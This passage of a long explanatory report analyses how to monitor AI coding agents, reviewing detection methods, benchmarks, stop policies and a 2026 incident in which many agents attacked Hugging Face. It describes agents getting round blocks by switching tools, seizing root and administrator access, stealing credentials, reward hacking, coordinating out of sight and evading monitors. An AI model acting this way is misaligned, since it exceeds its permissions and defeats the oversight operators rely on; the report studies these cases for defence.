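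Some older signs of an attacker are also less reliable now that agents produce them too. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to catch commands disguised with certain text formatting. Coding agents now produce similar formatting, apparently without trying to hide anything, and Sophos has had to narrow the rule. Sophos also blocked OpenAI's Codex from downloading Python from its official website because the agent had used a Windows tool that intruders often misuse for downloads. The agent tried several variations and, ten minutes later, switched to another tool, which Sophos also blocked.

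Sophos notes that this kind of switching used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely. Persistence after a refusal is therefore much weaker evidence than it was, but it is still worth recording because several of the agents in the 2026 incidents broke rules after failing at their assigned tasks.

Sophos suggests adjusting some rules for agents but leaving others unchanged, such as those that flag the decryption of browser credentials, which is risky regardless of who does it. An exception for one known add-on is reasonable, but exempting everything a coding agent starts would exclude nearly all the conduct the monitor is meant to detect.

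Elastic explains that such an exception is tempting because coding agents carry a reputable company's digital signature and run all day on developers' laptops, so the parent process in an alert looks trustworthy. In the case Elastic investigated, the agent often started a command line, which started other programs. A rule that checks only a program's immediate parent would identify the command line but not the agent.

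### Three ways to judge an action

A monitor can apply a fixed rule to an action, compare the action with what the task needs, or examine the sequence of actions it belongs to. Most working systems combine these methods, but each method fails in different ways.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Actions that are rare on that machine, such as a new administrator account | Harm done through permitted or common actions | Routine engineering work |
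| Departure from the task | Valid access used for another purpose | Harm that fits the assignment | Vague tasks and needs that nobody foresaw |
| Sequence across sessions | Harm spread over many small steps, sessions or agents | Very short attacks; actions that the logs cannot link | Coincidences in long records |

A fixed rule runs quickly, takes little compute, and needs no information about the agent's assignment. A reviewer can also see at once why it fired. Fixed rules work well for actions that almost never have a good reason on a particular machine, such as creating an administrator account on OpenAI's package server.

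Fixed rules work badly for common actions, and worse the longer an agent works. If each harmless action has a 1% chance of matching some rule, independently of the others, a task with 50 such actions has a 39% chance of triggering at least one false alert (1 − 0.99^50). Fixed rules also missed the start of the OpenAI incident, when agents left notes on a server they were allowed to write to.

Comparing an action with the agent's task partly addresses both problems. Before the agent starts, its operator can list the accounts, folders and outside addresses the work should require, and the monitor then looks for departures from that list. This lets a defender distinguish a scheduled job that a user requested from an identical job created while the agent was correcting spelling. The comparison also uses information that no system log contains, so its errors are less likely to overlap with those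 of other rules.

A monitor can compare an agent's actions with a list of what its task requires, but people seldom describe tasks precisely, so the list is hard to write. "Fix the deployment" could justify reading half a dozen configuration files and logging in to two services. If the list is too narrow, the monitor will raise an alert every time a missing package sends the agent to an unexpected website, and if it is too broad, almost nothing will count as a departure from the task. An agent that needs extra access can ask for it, which leaves the defender with a record of the request and the answer. Taking the access without asking is then an easily visible departure from the task.

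Some harmful actions look like part of the assigned task. The port sweep at OpenAI looked normal for a hacking test. If an agent's job is to make backups, sending a copy of the files to the wrong place could also look normal. A monitor can also misjudge the situation. Some of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated, which would have made its attack part of the exercise.

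A monitor that looks at sequences of actions can catch conduct in which no single step is alarming. An agent might read a credential file, log in as the account it found there, add a login key to that account and then open an outside connection. Each step has innocent explanations, but the whole sequence is much less common in ordinary work. It is more suspicious if the same credential appears in both the file and the login, because the two events are then directly linked and not just close together.

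Sometimes the sequence involves several agents. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents left a stolen signing key on a shared server, and agents running on a different model used it six days later. A monitor could not have connected the two events if it examined each session separately or only joined events that happened within an hour of each other.

Longer records contain more coincidences. A session of 50 actions contains 1,225 possible pairs of actions. Joining ten such sessions gives a monitor about 125,000 pairs to check, some of which will look like part of an attack by chance. Requiring the paired actions to share a credential, file or destination removes most of these false matches. The logs also have to show which agent took each action, which was not possible at OpenAI when many agents used the same server credential.

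Sequences also take time to develop, and a rogue deployment might succeed after only a few events. For very damaging actions, a fixed rule that triggers on the first step is better, even if it raises some false alarms. For everyday actions such as reading files and using credentials, comparison with the task is probably the most useful of the three methods, provided that the operator has written down what the task allows. Google DeepMind seems to have moved in a similar direction, since Shah and Flynn report that their review helped them move beyond keyword filters to patterns of behaviour.

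### Can language models recognise attack techniques in logs?

No human team could compare every action with its context across millions of tasks, so companies give much of this work to language models. Anand and colleagues tested language models on system logs using AuditBench, a benchmark of 51 recorded scenarios. The researchers made 25 on virtual machines by carrying out ATT&CK techniques or ordinary work such as installing software and programming. They took the other 26 from a public dataset released by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Five of the harmless scenarios were events that an existing detection system had wrongly flagged.

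The models had four tasks: deciding whether an alert was real, finding persistence, finding lateral movement and finding data theft. The researchers used both the raw logs and a condensed version in which each line names a program, an action and its target.

The table combines the results from the condensed logs for both sets of recordings. In the three middle columns, the first number is how many attacks the model found and the second is how many false reports it made. The last column covers the harmless recordings in the alert test, which the researchers cut into 166 segments.

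| Model | Persistence (of 9) | Lateral movement (of 24) | Data theft (of 7) | Harmless segments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 found, 3 false | 2 found, 3 false | 7 found, 3 false | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 found, 8 false | 5 found, 12 false | 5 found, 4 false | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 found, 42 false | 11 found, 45 false | 7 found, 37 false | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 found, 25 false | 12 found, 41 false | 7 found, 18 false | 80% |
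| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 found, 18 false | 5 found, 19 false | 3 found, 5 false | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most instances of persistence, but only 8 of its 50 reports were correct. Its 42 false reports amount to an error rate of only about 0.06% across the roughly 72,600 log lines it read. This is Axelsson's problem on a small scale. When attacks are rare, even a low error rate can make most reports false. Attacks are far rarer on a company's machines than in the benchmark, so the same error rate there would make an even larger share of reports false.

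The detection score in the alert test can also be misleading, because a model got credit for catching an attack if it flagged any segment of that recording. A model that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each caught all ten attacks, but they also flagged about four-fifths of the harmless segments. GPT-5 caught all ten and flagged only 9% of the harmless segments, which makes it a much better filter.

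The form of the log made a large difference to how well models detected attacks, though not always in the same direction. On the researchers' own persistence recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five attacks in the raw logs with no false reports, but in the condensed versions it found four and made eight false reports. GPT-5 mini found two attacks in the raw logs and four in the condensed ones. With only five attacks in the set, these scores could shift a lot on another sample, but a defender should still test a model on the actual logs it will read.

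Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, which matters for a company that wants to review every session cheaply. When a model correctly identified an attack, its explanation was usually accurate, so a human reviewer could use it.

These were 2025 models, and current ones may well do better. Other features of the benchmark probably make it easier than real monitoring. Anand and colleagues refined their instructions to the models by studying false alarms from some of the same recordings. They also left out attacks designed to deceive language models. Most of the DARPA recordings last 20 seconds, and the longest recording in the benchmark lasts 36 minutes, whereas the Hugging Face intrusion lasted days.

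AuditBench also provides little evidence on how to tell a coding agent's normal work from its misconduct. Its harmless recordings show what a human user might do. The instructions told the models what kind of attack to look for but not what work the user was supposed to be doing, which is probably the most useful information for judging an action. A benchmark of agent sessions that included their task descriptions would be a better test.

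### What monitors miss when they see only actions

A METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing its monitoring by acting in place of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It inferred that the models of the time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors this way, because they wrote down so much of their thinking.

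That reassurance lasts only as long as models need to write out their plans. Shah and Flynn expect models to learn to hide their reasoning or to reason without visible text, and developers will then have to rely more on behaviour and on inspecting a model's inner workings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that recent models were markedly more likely than earlier ones to get past monitors that see only actions.

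METR reviewed Anthropic's safeguards again in October 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, partly because of monitoring after the fact and measures that block actions, such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had the internal version of the report, and thought, based on examples Anthropic left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

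METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so it does not independently measure how many harmful actions the monitors miss. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says the company's comments did not change its conclusions.

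## Which alerts should stop an agent at once?

An alert should stop an agent at once if waiting for a person to review it risks more harm than a mistaken stop would cause. Few alerts meet this test on their own, but a new administrator account that the task did not require usually does. A scheduled job, a blocked outbound connection or a search for credentials usually calls for a smaller step first, such as disabling the job, though the right response can depend on the agent's task.

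### What makes an alert urgent?

Urgency depends on whether anyone can undo the harm, how fast the agent works, whether the action crosses an explicit boundary, and what a wrongful stop would cost. A simple calculation shows how these fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is correct, *H* the extra harm the agent could do while a person reviews it, and *C* the cost of stopping an agent that was doing nothing wrong. Stopping at once is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when

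*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

A company can sensibly stop an agent on an alert that is probably false when waiting could do much more damage than pausing. Suppose a wrongful pause would waste $50 of work, while an hour's delay would allow $10,000 of damage. The company should then pause the agent if the alert has more than about a 0.5% chance of being correct. If the pause would interrupt a payroll run and cost $5,000, that threshold would rise to about 33%.

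*H* covers only the harm that the agent could do during the review, so it depends on how fast the agent acts and whether the damage can be reversed. At their pace on the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents would have taken over 300 more actions during an hour's review. A password can be sent out too quickly for any stop to prevent it, so the defender has to block the transfer in advance or replace the password. Model weights take longer to transfer, which gives the defender more time to act, but they are much harder to recover. Pausing a suspicious upload of that size therefore makes sense even on weak evidence, because a legitimate upload can resume later. AISI notes that the potential harm generally grows with the agent's access and the stakes of its task.

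An explicit boundary is a limit set in advance, such as a ban on changing who may act as root. An alert is more likely to be correct when an agent has crossed one, because the reviewer has less to interpret. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site with a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had root privileges, used them to give itself lasting root access, and changed the time. A monitor that compared these actions with the task might have accepted them, since the agent was doing what it had been told to do, but they would clearly have broken a fixed ban on changing root access.

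The harm from a wrongful stop depends on how much the defender stops. Holding one action for approval may delay the work by a few minutes, while ending a long run can waste a day's work. Stopping an agent halfway through a database change could cause damage, so it may be safer to let that step finish and block the next one. Checking actions before they run also costs money. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* advertises a monitor that does this, and says its cheaper version adds 1–3% to costs, with slightly lower fidelity. This figure comes from the seller and doesn't include losses from stopping harmless work.

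### What do published policies require?

According to Shah and Flynn, Google DeepMind can review low-risk, reversible actions after a delay and repair any damage quickly, but must block particularly high-risk ones, such as major cyberattacks, before they run. The required response also depends on the model's ability to carry out an attack, rated from R1 to R3. The same alert could therefore lead to delayed review for one agent and immediate blocking for another.

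This division works well when a single action is plainly dangerous, but less well when harm builds up from small steps. At OpenAI, for example, the agents' first notes on the package server looked low-risk and reversible. A company that relies on delayed review needs to finish it before the next few steps can build on the first and cause harm.

OpenAI's policy is to aim to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring of agents' reasoning finds something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, responders found agents using a forbidden route into the network and let the run continue.

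If both steps took the full half-hour, agents would have about an hour between the monitor's finding and the pause. In the July incident, agents obtained administrator rights on the package server at 20:15 on 26 June and had created two accounts by 20:37. A pause at 21:15 would have come too late to prevent the accounts, but before the agents downloaded a plug-in at 23:01. On 19 July, a pause an hour after the 12:03 alert would have come 100 minutes before agents read 956 of OpenAI's secrets. That alert came from a network security tool, so the rule would have helped only if OpenAI had also applied it to those tools.

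The word "conclusively" could lead to many pauses, because responders in a hacking test may often be unable to rule out misconduct with that certainty in half an hour. This is acceptable for a test, which can usually restart, but a mistaken pause would do much more harm to a customer whose agent was handling live orders.

OpenAI is also working on parts of the policy that don't depend on a quick human decision:

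- Software would end an evaluation automatically if the staff on call did not respond to a page within a short time.
- Responders would be able to halt all work of one kind, by agent, task or type of evaluation. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so stopping them one at a time would have been hopeless.
- A list of triggers would set the response to each level of severity. It would include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover the message board.

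For AISI, earlier detection should matter more than a faster response. In July it ended every run within an hour of its alert, but the misconduct had begun three days earlier. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it has since tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and that it can now resume most of its evaluations. AISI had said that the new monitoring would be able to flag or block actions outside a test's scope as they happen.

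Hugging Face now pages someone within minutes when its system rates a signal as serious, so these alerts reach a person sooner. During the attack, it had fewer options than OpenAI because the agents were running on other people's computers. It could cut off their access and replace stolen credentials, but it could not stop the agents.

OpenAI's time limits start when a monitor flags something, and that monitor depends heavily on what agents write about their plans. AISI found that agents are becoming harder to monitor, so records of actions such as creating an administrator account should be able to trigger a stop without supporting evidence from the agent's reasoning.

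### How early do monitors notice?

A monitor can correctly identify a harmful session but raise the alert too late to prevent the damage. *StepShield* (Felicia, Eniolade and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that scores both whether and when a monitor raises an alert. The first version, from January 2026, has 9,213 step-by-step recordings of coding agents. In recordings that contain a violation, a label marks the step where it begins.

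A later version adds 216 recordings, half of them harmless, that the researchers did not use to develop their monitors. It sorts violations into six categories: data exfiltration, privilege escalation, resource hijacking, destructive actions, covert persistence and supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. These categories are closer to ATT&CK than those in the first version, which included cheating on tests and falsely reporting that a task was complete.

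Language models wrote the recordings from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns, and each recording is only 3 to 20 steps long. Some patterns come from the researchers' own experience running coding agents at several organisations, where one agent copied access keys to an outside address while moving a data system and another raised its own permissions during a routine software update.

The benchmark has three measures of timing:

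- The *early intervention rate* is the share of detected violations that the monitor flags between the step where the violation begins and three steps later.
- The *intervention gap* is the average number of steps between the start of the violation and the alert. A negative gap means that the alert came too early, during harmless work.
- *Tokens saved* is the share of the harmful part of the session that a stop at the alert would prevent, measured by the amount of text.

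The monitor receives each action before it runs, so an alert at the first harmful step can still prevent that step. The table gives the main results for the 216 new recordings.

| Monitor | Violations detected | Of those, flagged in time | Harmless recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 fixed text patterns | 86% | 23% | 78% |
| 23 categories of explicit rule | 24% | 8% | 25% |
| Language model (GPT-4.1 mini) | 95% | 89% | 6% |
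| Text patterns, with unclear cases sent to the language model | 76% | 40% | 44% |

The text patterns detected most violations, but they raised the alert an average of five steps before the violation began because they matched ordinary code. Raising the alert at a random step would have scored 24% on timing, slightly better than the patterns did. The language model flagged about 85% of all violations in time (it detected 95%, and 89% of those detections were in time), compared with about 20% for the patterns.

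The combined monitor did badly because it treated the text-pattern result as final whenever confidence in that result seemed high. A first filter that uses little compute is still useful for choosing what to send to a better monitor, but these results are a good reason not to let it stop agents by itself.

The language model's timing was perfect for supply-chain attacks, destructive actions and resource hijacking. It was worse for covert persistence (89%), data exfiltration (78%) and privilege escalation (72%), the categories closest to self-exfiltration and power-seeking. Each category has only about 18 violations, so one case can shift a score by five or six percentage points.

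Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, flagged only one of the 108 harmless recordings but missed 12% of the violations. It would suit automatic stops better than GPT-4.1 mini, because a wrongful stop does more harm than an unnecessary review. A company could use both, with GPT-4.1 mini selecting recordings for people to review and o4-mini triggering automatic stops.

These results depend heavily on the test set. On 1,278 older recordings, the language model flagged 36% of the harmless ones and the text patterns 19%, reversing their ranking. Felicia and colleagues explain that they developed the patterns on recordings made from the same templates, which made the older set too easy for the patterns and too hard for the model. The explanation is reasonable, but a company should still test a monitor on its own agents' records before letting it stop an agent.

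The researchers also estimate that if 8.1% of sessions contained a violation, a rate they call realistic, 60% of the language model's alerts would be correct. If ten tasks in a million were harmful, as in the earlier example, about one alert in 6,000 would be correct.

A three-step allowance is lenient for irreversible actions. When the researchers allowed only one step on the older recordings, the language model's early intervention rate fell from 59% to 34%. The model also did worse on longer recordings, scoring 71% on those of 3 to 8 steps and 47% on those of 15 to 20, and real agents often take hundreds of steps. It did best when it saw only the five previous steps rather than everything the agent had done so far. The scores also don't account for severity, so deleting a database counts the same as a minor change in permissions. StepShield can therefore show which monitor is fast enough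 to stop an agent, but not which alerts should trigger a stop.

### Why remove a permission the agent doesn't need?

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes an AI system's affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions, which define what it may do with them. An agent with access to a social media site might be allowed to read posts there but not to use every other feature. The *Playbook* recommends limiting each permission to the minimum the task requires.

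It is difficult to know which permissions a task requires. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) suggests working backwards from an AI system's mistakes. An organisation first tests the system on questions that resemble its intended work. It then lists the affordances and permissions the system would need to act on each wrong answer. Finally, it removes those that acting on the correct answer does not require.

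In one example, an intelligence agency uses an AI system to help classify documents. An analyst cleared for secret material asks it to summarise handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines have no classification marking. The correct response is to propose markings for a human to confirm and leave those lines out of the summary. Wrong responses include treating the lines as unclassified or summarising them without a marking, either of which could reveal top-secret material. The system has ten permissions. Removing the permissions to write markings into the notes and to summarise unmarked lines blocks every wrong response but still allows the correct one.

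Pistillo and colleagues present this as a way to prevent harm, and their example illustrates the method without testing it. The method can find only the dangers that the test questions cover. It should also make alerts clearer, although the paper does not argue this. While the system has permission to summarise unmarked lines, a log entry showing that it did so could be routine. Once the agency removes that permission, the same attempt produces a refusal, which a system responding correctly would not trigger.

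Taking away a permission could make alerts about attempts to use it much more accurate. Suppose agents create accounts in 1,000 harmless tasks and 5 harmful ones. An alert for every new account would be correct about 0.5% of the time. If the company removed the permission and had staff create the accounts, agents might still try by mistake in 10 harmless tasks. With the same 5 harmful attempts, a third of the alerts would be correct.

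Removing the permission also makes each alert less urgent, because the action fails. In the earlier calculation, *p* goes up and *H* goes down. The agent may still look for another way to do the same thing, as one of OpenAI's agents did after its connection was blocked on 9 July. A refusal gives the defender time to look at the agent's next actions, but that time may be short.

An agent that is denied a permission may also ask a person to grant it. The *Playbook* warns that highly capable systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more than they should. Such requests should go to someone who knows the task.

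### Four alerts

The answers in the table apply these criteria to four common alerts. They are judgements, not rules from any company's policy.

| Alert | Task that makes it routine | Task that makes it a reason to stop | First response if the task is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| New administrator account | Setting up a server for a named colleague | Fixing a bug in a program | Pause the agent and disable the account |
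| Scheduled job | Running tests every night | Correcting spelling on a web page, if the job is about to run | Disable the job and let the agent continue |
| Blocked outbound connection | Installing software | Any task in a sealed environment, if the agent then tries another route | Keep the block and check the agent's next actions |
| Search for credentials | Scanning code for exposed passwords | Editing a web page, if the agent then tries to log in | Block the use of anything it found |

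A new administrator account justifies pausing the agent that created it, even before anyone knows the explanation. A defender can delete the account in seconds, but whoever uses it before then can create more accounts, install programs or change the logs. Pausing one agent may not be enough. On OpenAI's package server, one agent obtained administrator rights and another used them to create an account, so the defender also has to disable the account and revoke the rights used to create it. In a hacking test, creating an administrator account on the practice target may be part of the task, but creating one on the server that supplies software is a reason to stop the agent.

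A scheduled job should be reviewed before it next runs. A job set for midnight leaves the afternoon for review, but one that runs every minute leaves almost no time, so a monitor should hold it before it takes effect. Disabling the job usually disrupts little, and the agent can carry on with its other work. The task may explain why a job exists but not what it does. Felicia and colleagues report that a coding agent added a lasting cron job while setting up a system for automatic testing and release. Such systems often use scheduled jobs, so a reviewer would have had to read this one to see what it did. If a job sends data to an unfamiliar address or starts another agent without permission, the agent that created it should be stopped too.

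A blocked connection has done no harm yet, and the agent's next action is more informative. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but the agent had no internet access. It first tried to open the files, as the task required, and failed. It then tried to break into the package server to get outside material, which the task did not call for. Stopping it at that point would have lost nothing, since it could not have finished the task anyway.

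Impossible tasks seem to be a risk in themselves. The ExploitGym test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. When an agent has been stuck for a long time, a defender could reasonably stop it on weaker evidence and then check whether the task is possible.

An alert that an agent is searching for credentials is less urgent than one that it is using them, because the owner can still replace any credentials the agent has read. An agent scanning code for exposed passwords should only report what it finds. If it tests a password by logging in, it has probably gone beyond its task, and the monitor should stop it.

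Acting at that point would have left plenty of time in July, even after an hour-long review. The agent that found 14 Hugging Face credentials had tested them and shared them on the message board by 09:41 on 10 July, about 19 hours before the first Hugging Face worker revealed its settings. But once the credentials were on the board, stopping that agent would not have kept the other agents from getting them. OpenAI would also have had to block the board and ask Hugging Face to revoke the credentials.

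## Do these actions show that an agent seeks power?

An agent that creates an unauthorised administrator account has gained power in the ordinary sense, whatever its reasons. But this doesn't show that the agent values power or would keep seeking it after its task, because agents with very different goals could do the same thing. The best public evidence on motive comes from the Hugging Face case, where most of the agents whose reasons investigators examined seem to have been trying to pass a test.

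### Why most goals might favour gaining power

According to Gallow's summary in *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent AI system could have almost any goal, so its intelligence alone gives no reason to expect goals like ours. He also argues that some means are useful for almost any goal. For example, a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more with more computers, and none after someone switches it off. Omohundro's "drives" rest on similar reasoning. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example from Atari games, where staying alive helps a program both to finish the game and to satisfy a built-in curiosity.

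Alexander Turner and colleagues put the idea into mathematical form in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), which Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1. An agent in a high-power state could therefore do well under many goals.

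A simple count shows why an agent would often avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and settle in any of three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them, so an agent that cares mainly about where it ends up would stay on in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version. If one choice leads to futures that include a relabelled copy of everything the other choice offers, and the agent cannot reach those futures another way, at least as many assignments of reward favour the first choice as the second. They also conjectured that agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

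### Objections from Gallow and Thorstad

Gallow and Thorstad both distinguish what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with many goals, but most people don't try to become one because it would take time and they might fail. Thorstad adds that someone who wants money may still refuse to rob a bank because they also care about other people and the law. Predictions of catastrophe depend on an even stronger claim, that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without necessarily destroying their rivals.

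Gallow also tests Bostrom's claim directly by supposing that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random and working out what it would then be rational for the agent to choose. Three biases appear:

- The agent leans towards actions with more predictable results.
- In many decisions, it leans towards keeping its present desires.
- It leans towards choices that lead to more choices later.

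The third bias favours options that lead to more possible choices. If an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one, it will take the first only if it prefers that prize to the other nine. With random desires, the chance of that is one in ten, so it will probably wait. But this bias is different from wanting to survive. Gallow imagines a game of Russian roulette in which each survivor may play again, while refusing to play ends the game. The bias favours playing, because playing leads to more possible choices.

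Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better technology, better cognition or more resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Thorstad's main objections to the theorems concern the counting. Suppose a developer replaces the single shutdown state with a thousand harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. In the example above, about 99.7% of reward assignments would then favour entering this region. If the theorems predict behaviour, adding such states would be an easy way to remove the danger. But counting states is a poor guide to what a clever agent will do if it would see that the thousand states amount to being shut down.

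The count also treats every assignment of rewards as equally relevant, although an agent acts on the goals it has. Thorstad compares this to a person who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but this doesn't mean the person nearly became a criminal, because upbringing, like training, doesn't produce random values.

These objections seem strong against the claim that intelligence and arbitrary goals are enough to lead to catastrophe. They are weaker against a claim about particular systems, because training could favour seeking access even if randomly chosen goals would not.

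Defenders have replied with more modest claims. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the argument contains some truth but may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which a coding agent in a container is very unlikely to have. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage for an agent whatever its goal, so it needs no assumptions about how goals are distributed. It acknowledges that this establishes an incentive but not its strength, and so is not a prediction.

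Even if the argument is right, someone reading logs can't easily use it to infer an agent's goal. The more goals that would lead an agent to take a credential, the less that action reveals about which goal it has. If an agent preparing to escape and an agent fixing a website would each take the credential 90% of the time, seeing an agent take it doesn't change the odds between the two explanations.

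### Four explanations for one login

Suppose an agent publishing a website logs in with a colleague's credential. It may have a lasting aim of gaining power and be collecting access for later use. It may want the credential only because its own doesn't work. It may be reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Or it may be following instructions that an outsider planted in something it read.

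Reward hacking is easy to confuse with determination to finish a job. In a training case that OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files to where the original was stored, gained access to it and copied the answer. The agent received a high score without doing the work, and training then reinforced the behaviour. An agent that uses a colleague's key to publish a real website also breaks a rule, but it completes the task the user wanted done.

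The table lists further evidence that could distinguish between the explanations. Its entries are inferences about what each kind of agent would tend to do, and a real case may fit more than one row.

| Explanation | After the task is done | Change that should stop the behaviour | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting aim of gaining power | Keeps the access or adds to it | Few changes to the task would | The same agent's conduct on unrelated tasks |
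| Access to finish the task | Stops using the credential | Giving the agent a working credential of its own | Failed attempts just before the login |
| Reward hacking | Stops once the score is safe | Removing the shortcut or changing how the task is scored | The scoring rules and what the agent believed about them |
| Planted instructions | Does whatever the instructions say | Removing the planted text | Web pages, files and messages the agent had read |

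An agent's written reasoning is the quickest evidence to check and often the most specific. But it can be incomplete, and an agent with a lasting aim of gaining power would have the most reason to omit it. Innocent-sounding reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than an open admission of cheating.

What an agent does after its task is harder to fake but often impossible to observe, because many operators delete the agent's container as soon as it submits its work. A defender could instead revoke the credential, leave the agent running under close watch for a while, and record whether it tries to log in again. An agent that has finished the website has no obvious task-related reason to log in.

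Reruns are probably the best test, if the defender changes one thing at a time and runs each version many times. If an agent took the colleague's credential in 40 of 100 reruns, but in only 2 of 100 when it had a working credential of its own, the missing access would explain most of the behaviour. Anthropic did something similar when it restarted Mythos 5 from earlier points in its transcripts with edited evidence. But a capable model may recognise a rerun as a test, so good conduct in a rerun is less informative than bad conduct.

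### What did the agents in the Hugging Face attack want?

OpenAI concluded that the agents were reward hacking and were looking for solutions to steal. It attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a model trained to be very persistent, and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments.

Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but say they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. The agents already had answers, because within four hours of the main message board's creation they had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task, according to the investigators' summary. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. Most of their later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was aimed at learning how the scorer worked.

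The investigators had AI agents tag the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave for joining. An attacker could have several reasons. All 100 joined during the busiest hour for new participants.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
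| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol tagged understanding or reaching the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully, and they found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its tags may be too charitable.

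The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting their generated answers about two days before the attack began. A defender who knew only how the test was scored would have seen no reason for the agents to break into Hugging Face. An investigator therefore needs to know both an agent's actual incentives and what it believed they were to explain its actions.

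Some of the reasons are closer to what Bostrom predicted. Two-thirds of the agents were interested in infrastructure or credentials in general. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers had no clear plan for what it would find there, and reasoned that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". It sought access that might be useful, though still as part of an effort to pass a test. One of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest in the attack once other agents found no link between Hugging Face and the programs they had to exploit, which suggests that its interest depended on the task. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

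The agents cared less about their own survival than the theory might suggest. Several volunteered for experiments that risked ending their runs or failing their tasks, because the results would help others. One coordinator approved such an experiment only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath". Many volunteers already believed they would fail, so they had little to lose, and others came under pressure. An aim shared by hundreds of copies also does not depend on any one of them surviving. The experiments are therefore evidence against a strong drive for individual self-preservation, but not against a group of agents seeking power together.

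Nobody could observe what the agents would have done with their access after succeeding. Many had impossible tasks, and all the main coordinators' runs ended abruptly on 12 July. When Hugging Face revoked its credentials the next day, some of the remaining agents decided to wait or told the others that a route had closed. But agents also broke into OpenAI's package server again that day.

On 19 July, agents running on another model took control of an OpenAI cluster. This looks more like power-seeking than many of the earlier actions, but the investigators did not examine that day's events. OpenAI attributes the agents' actions in general to attempts to solve the tests, but there is much less evidence for that day about why individual agents acted as they did.

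### Did the agents know they were crossing a line?

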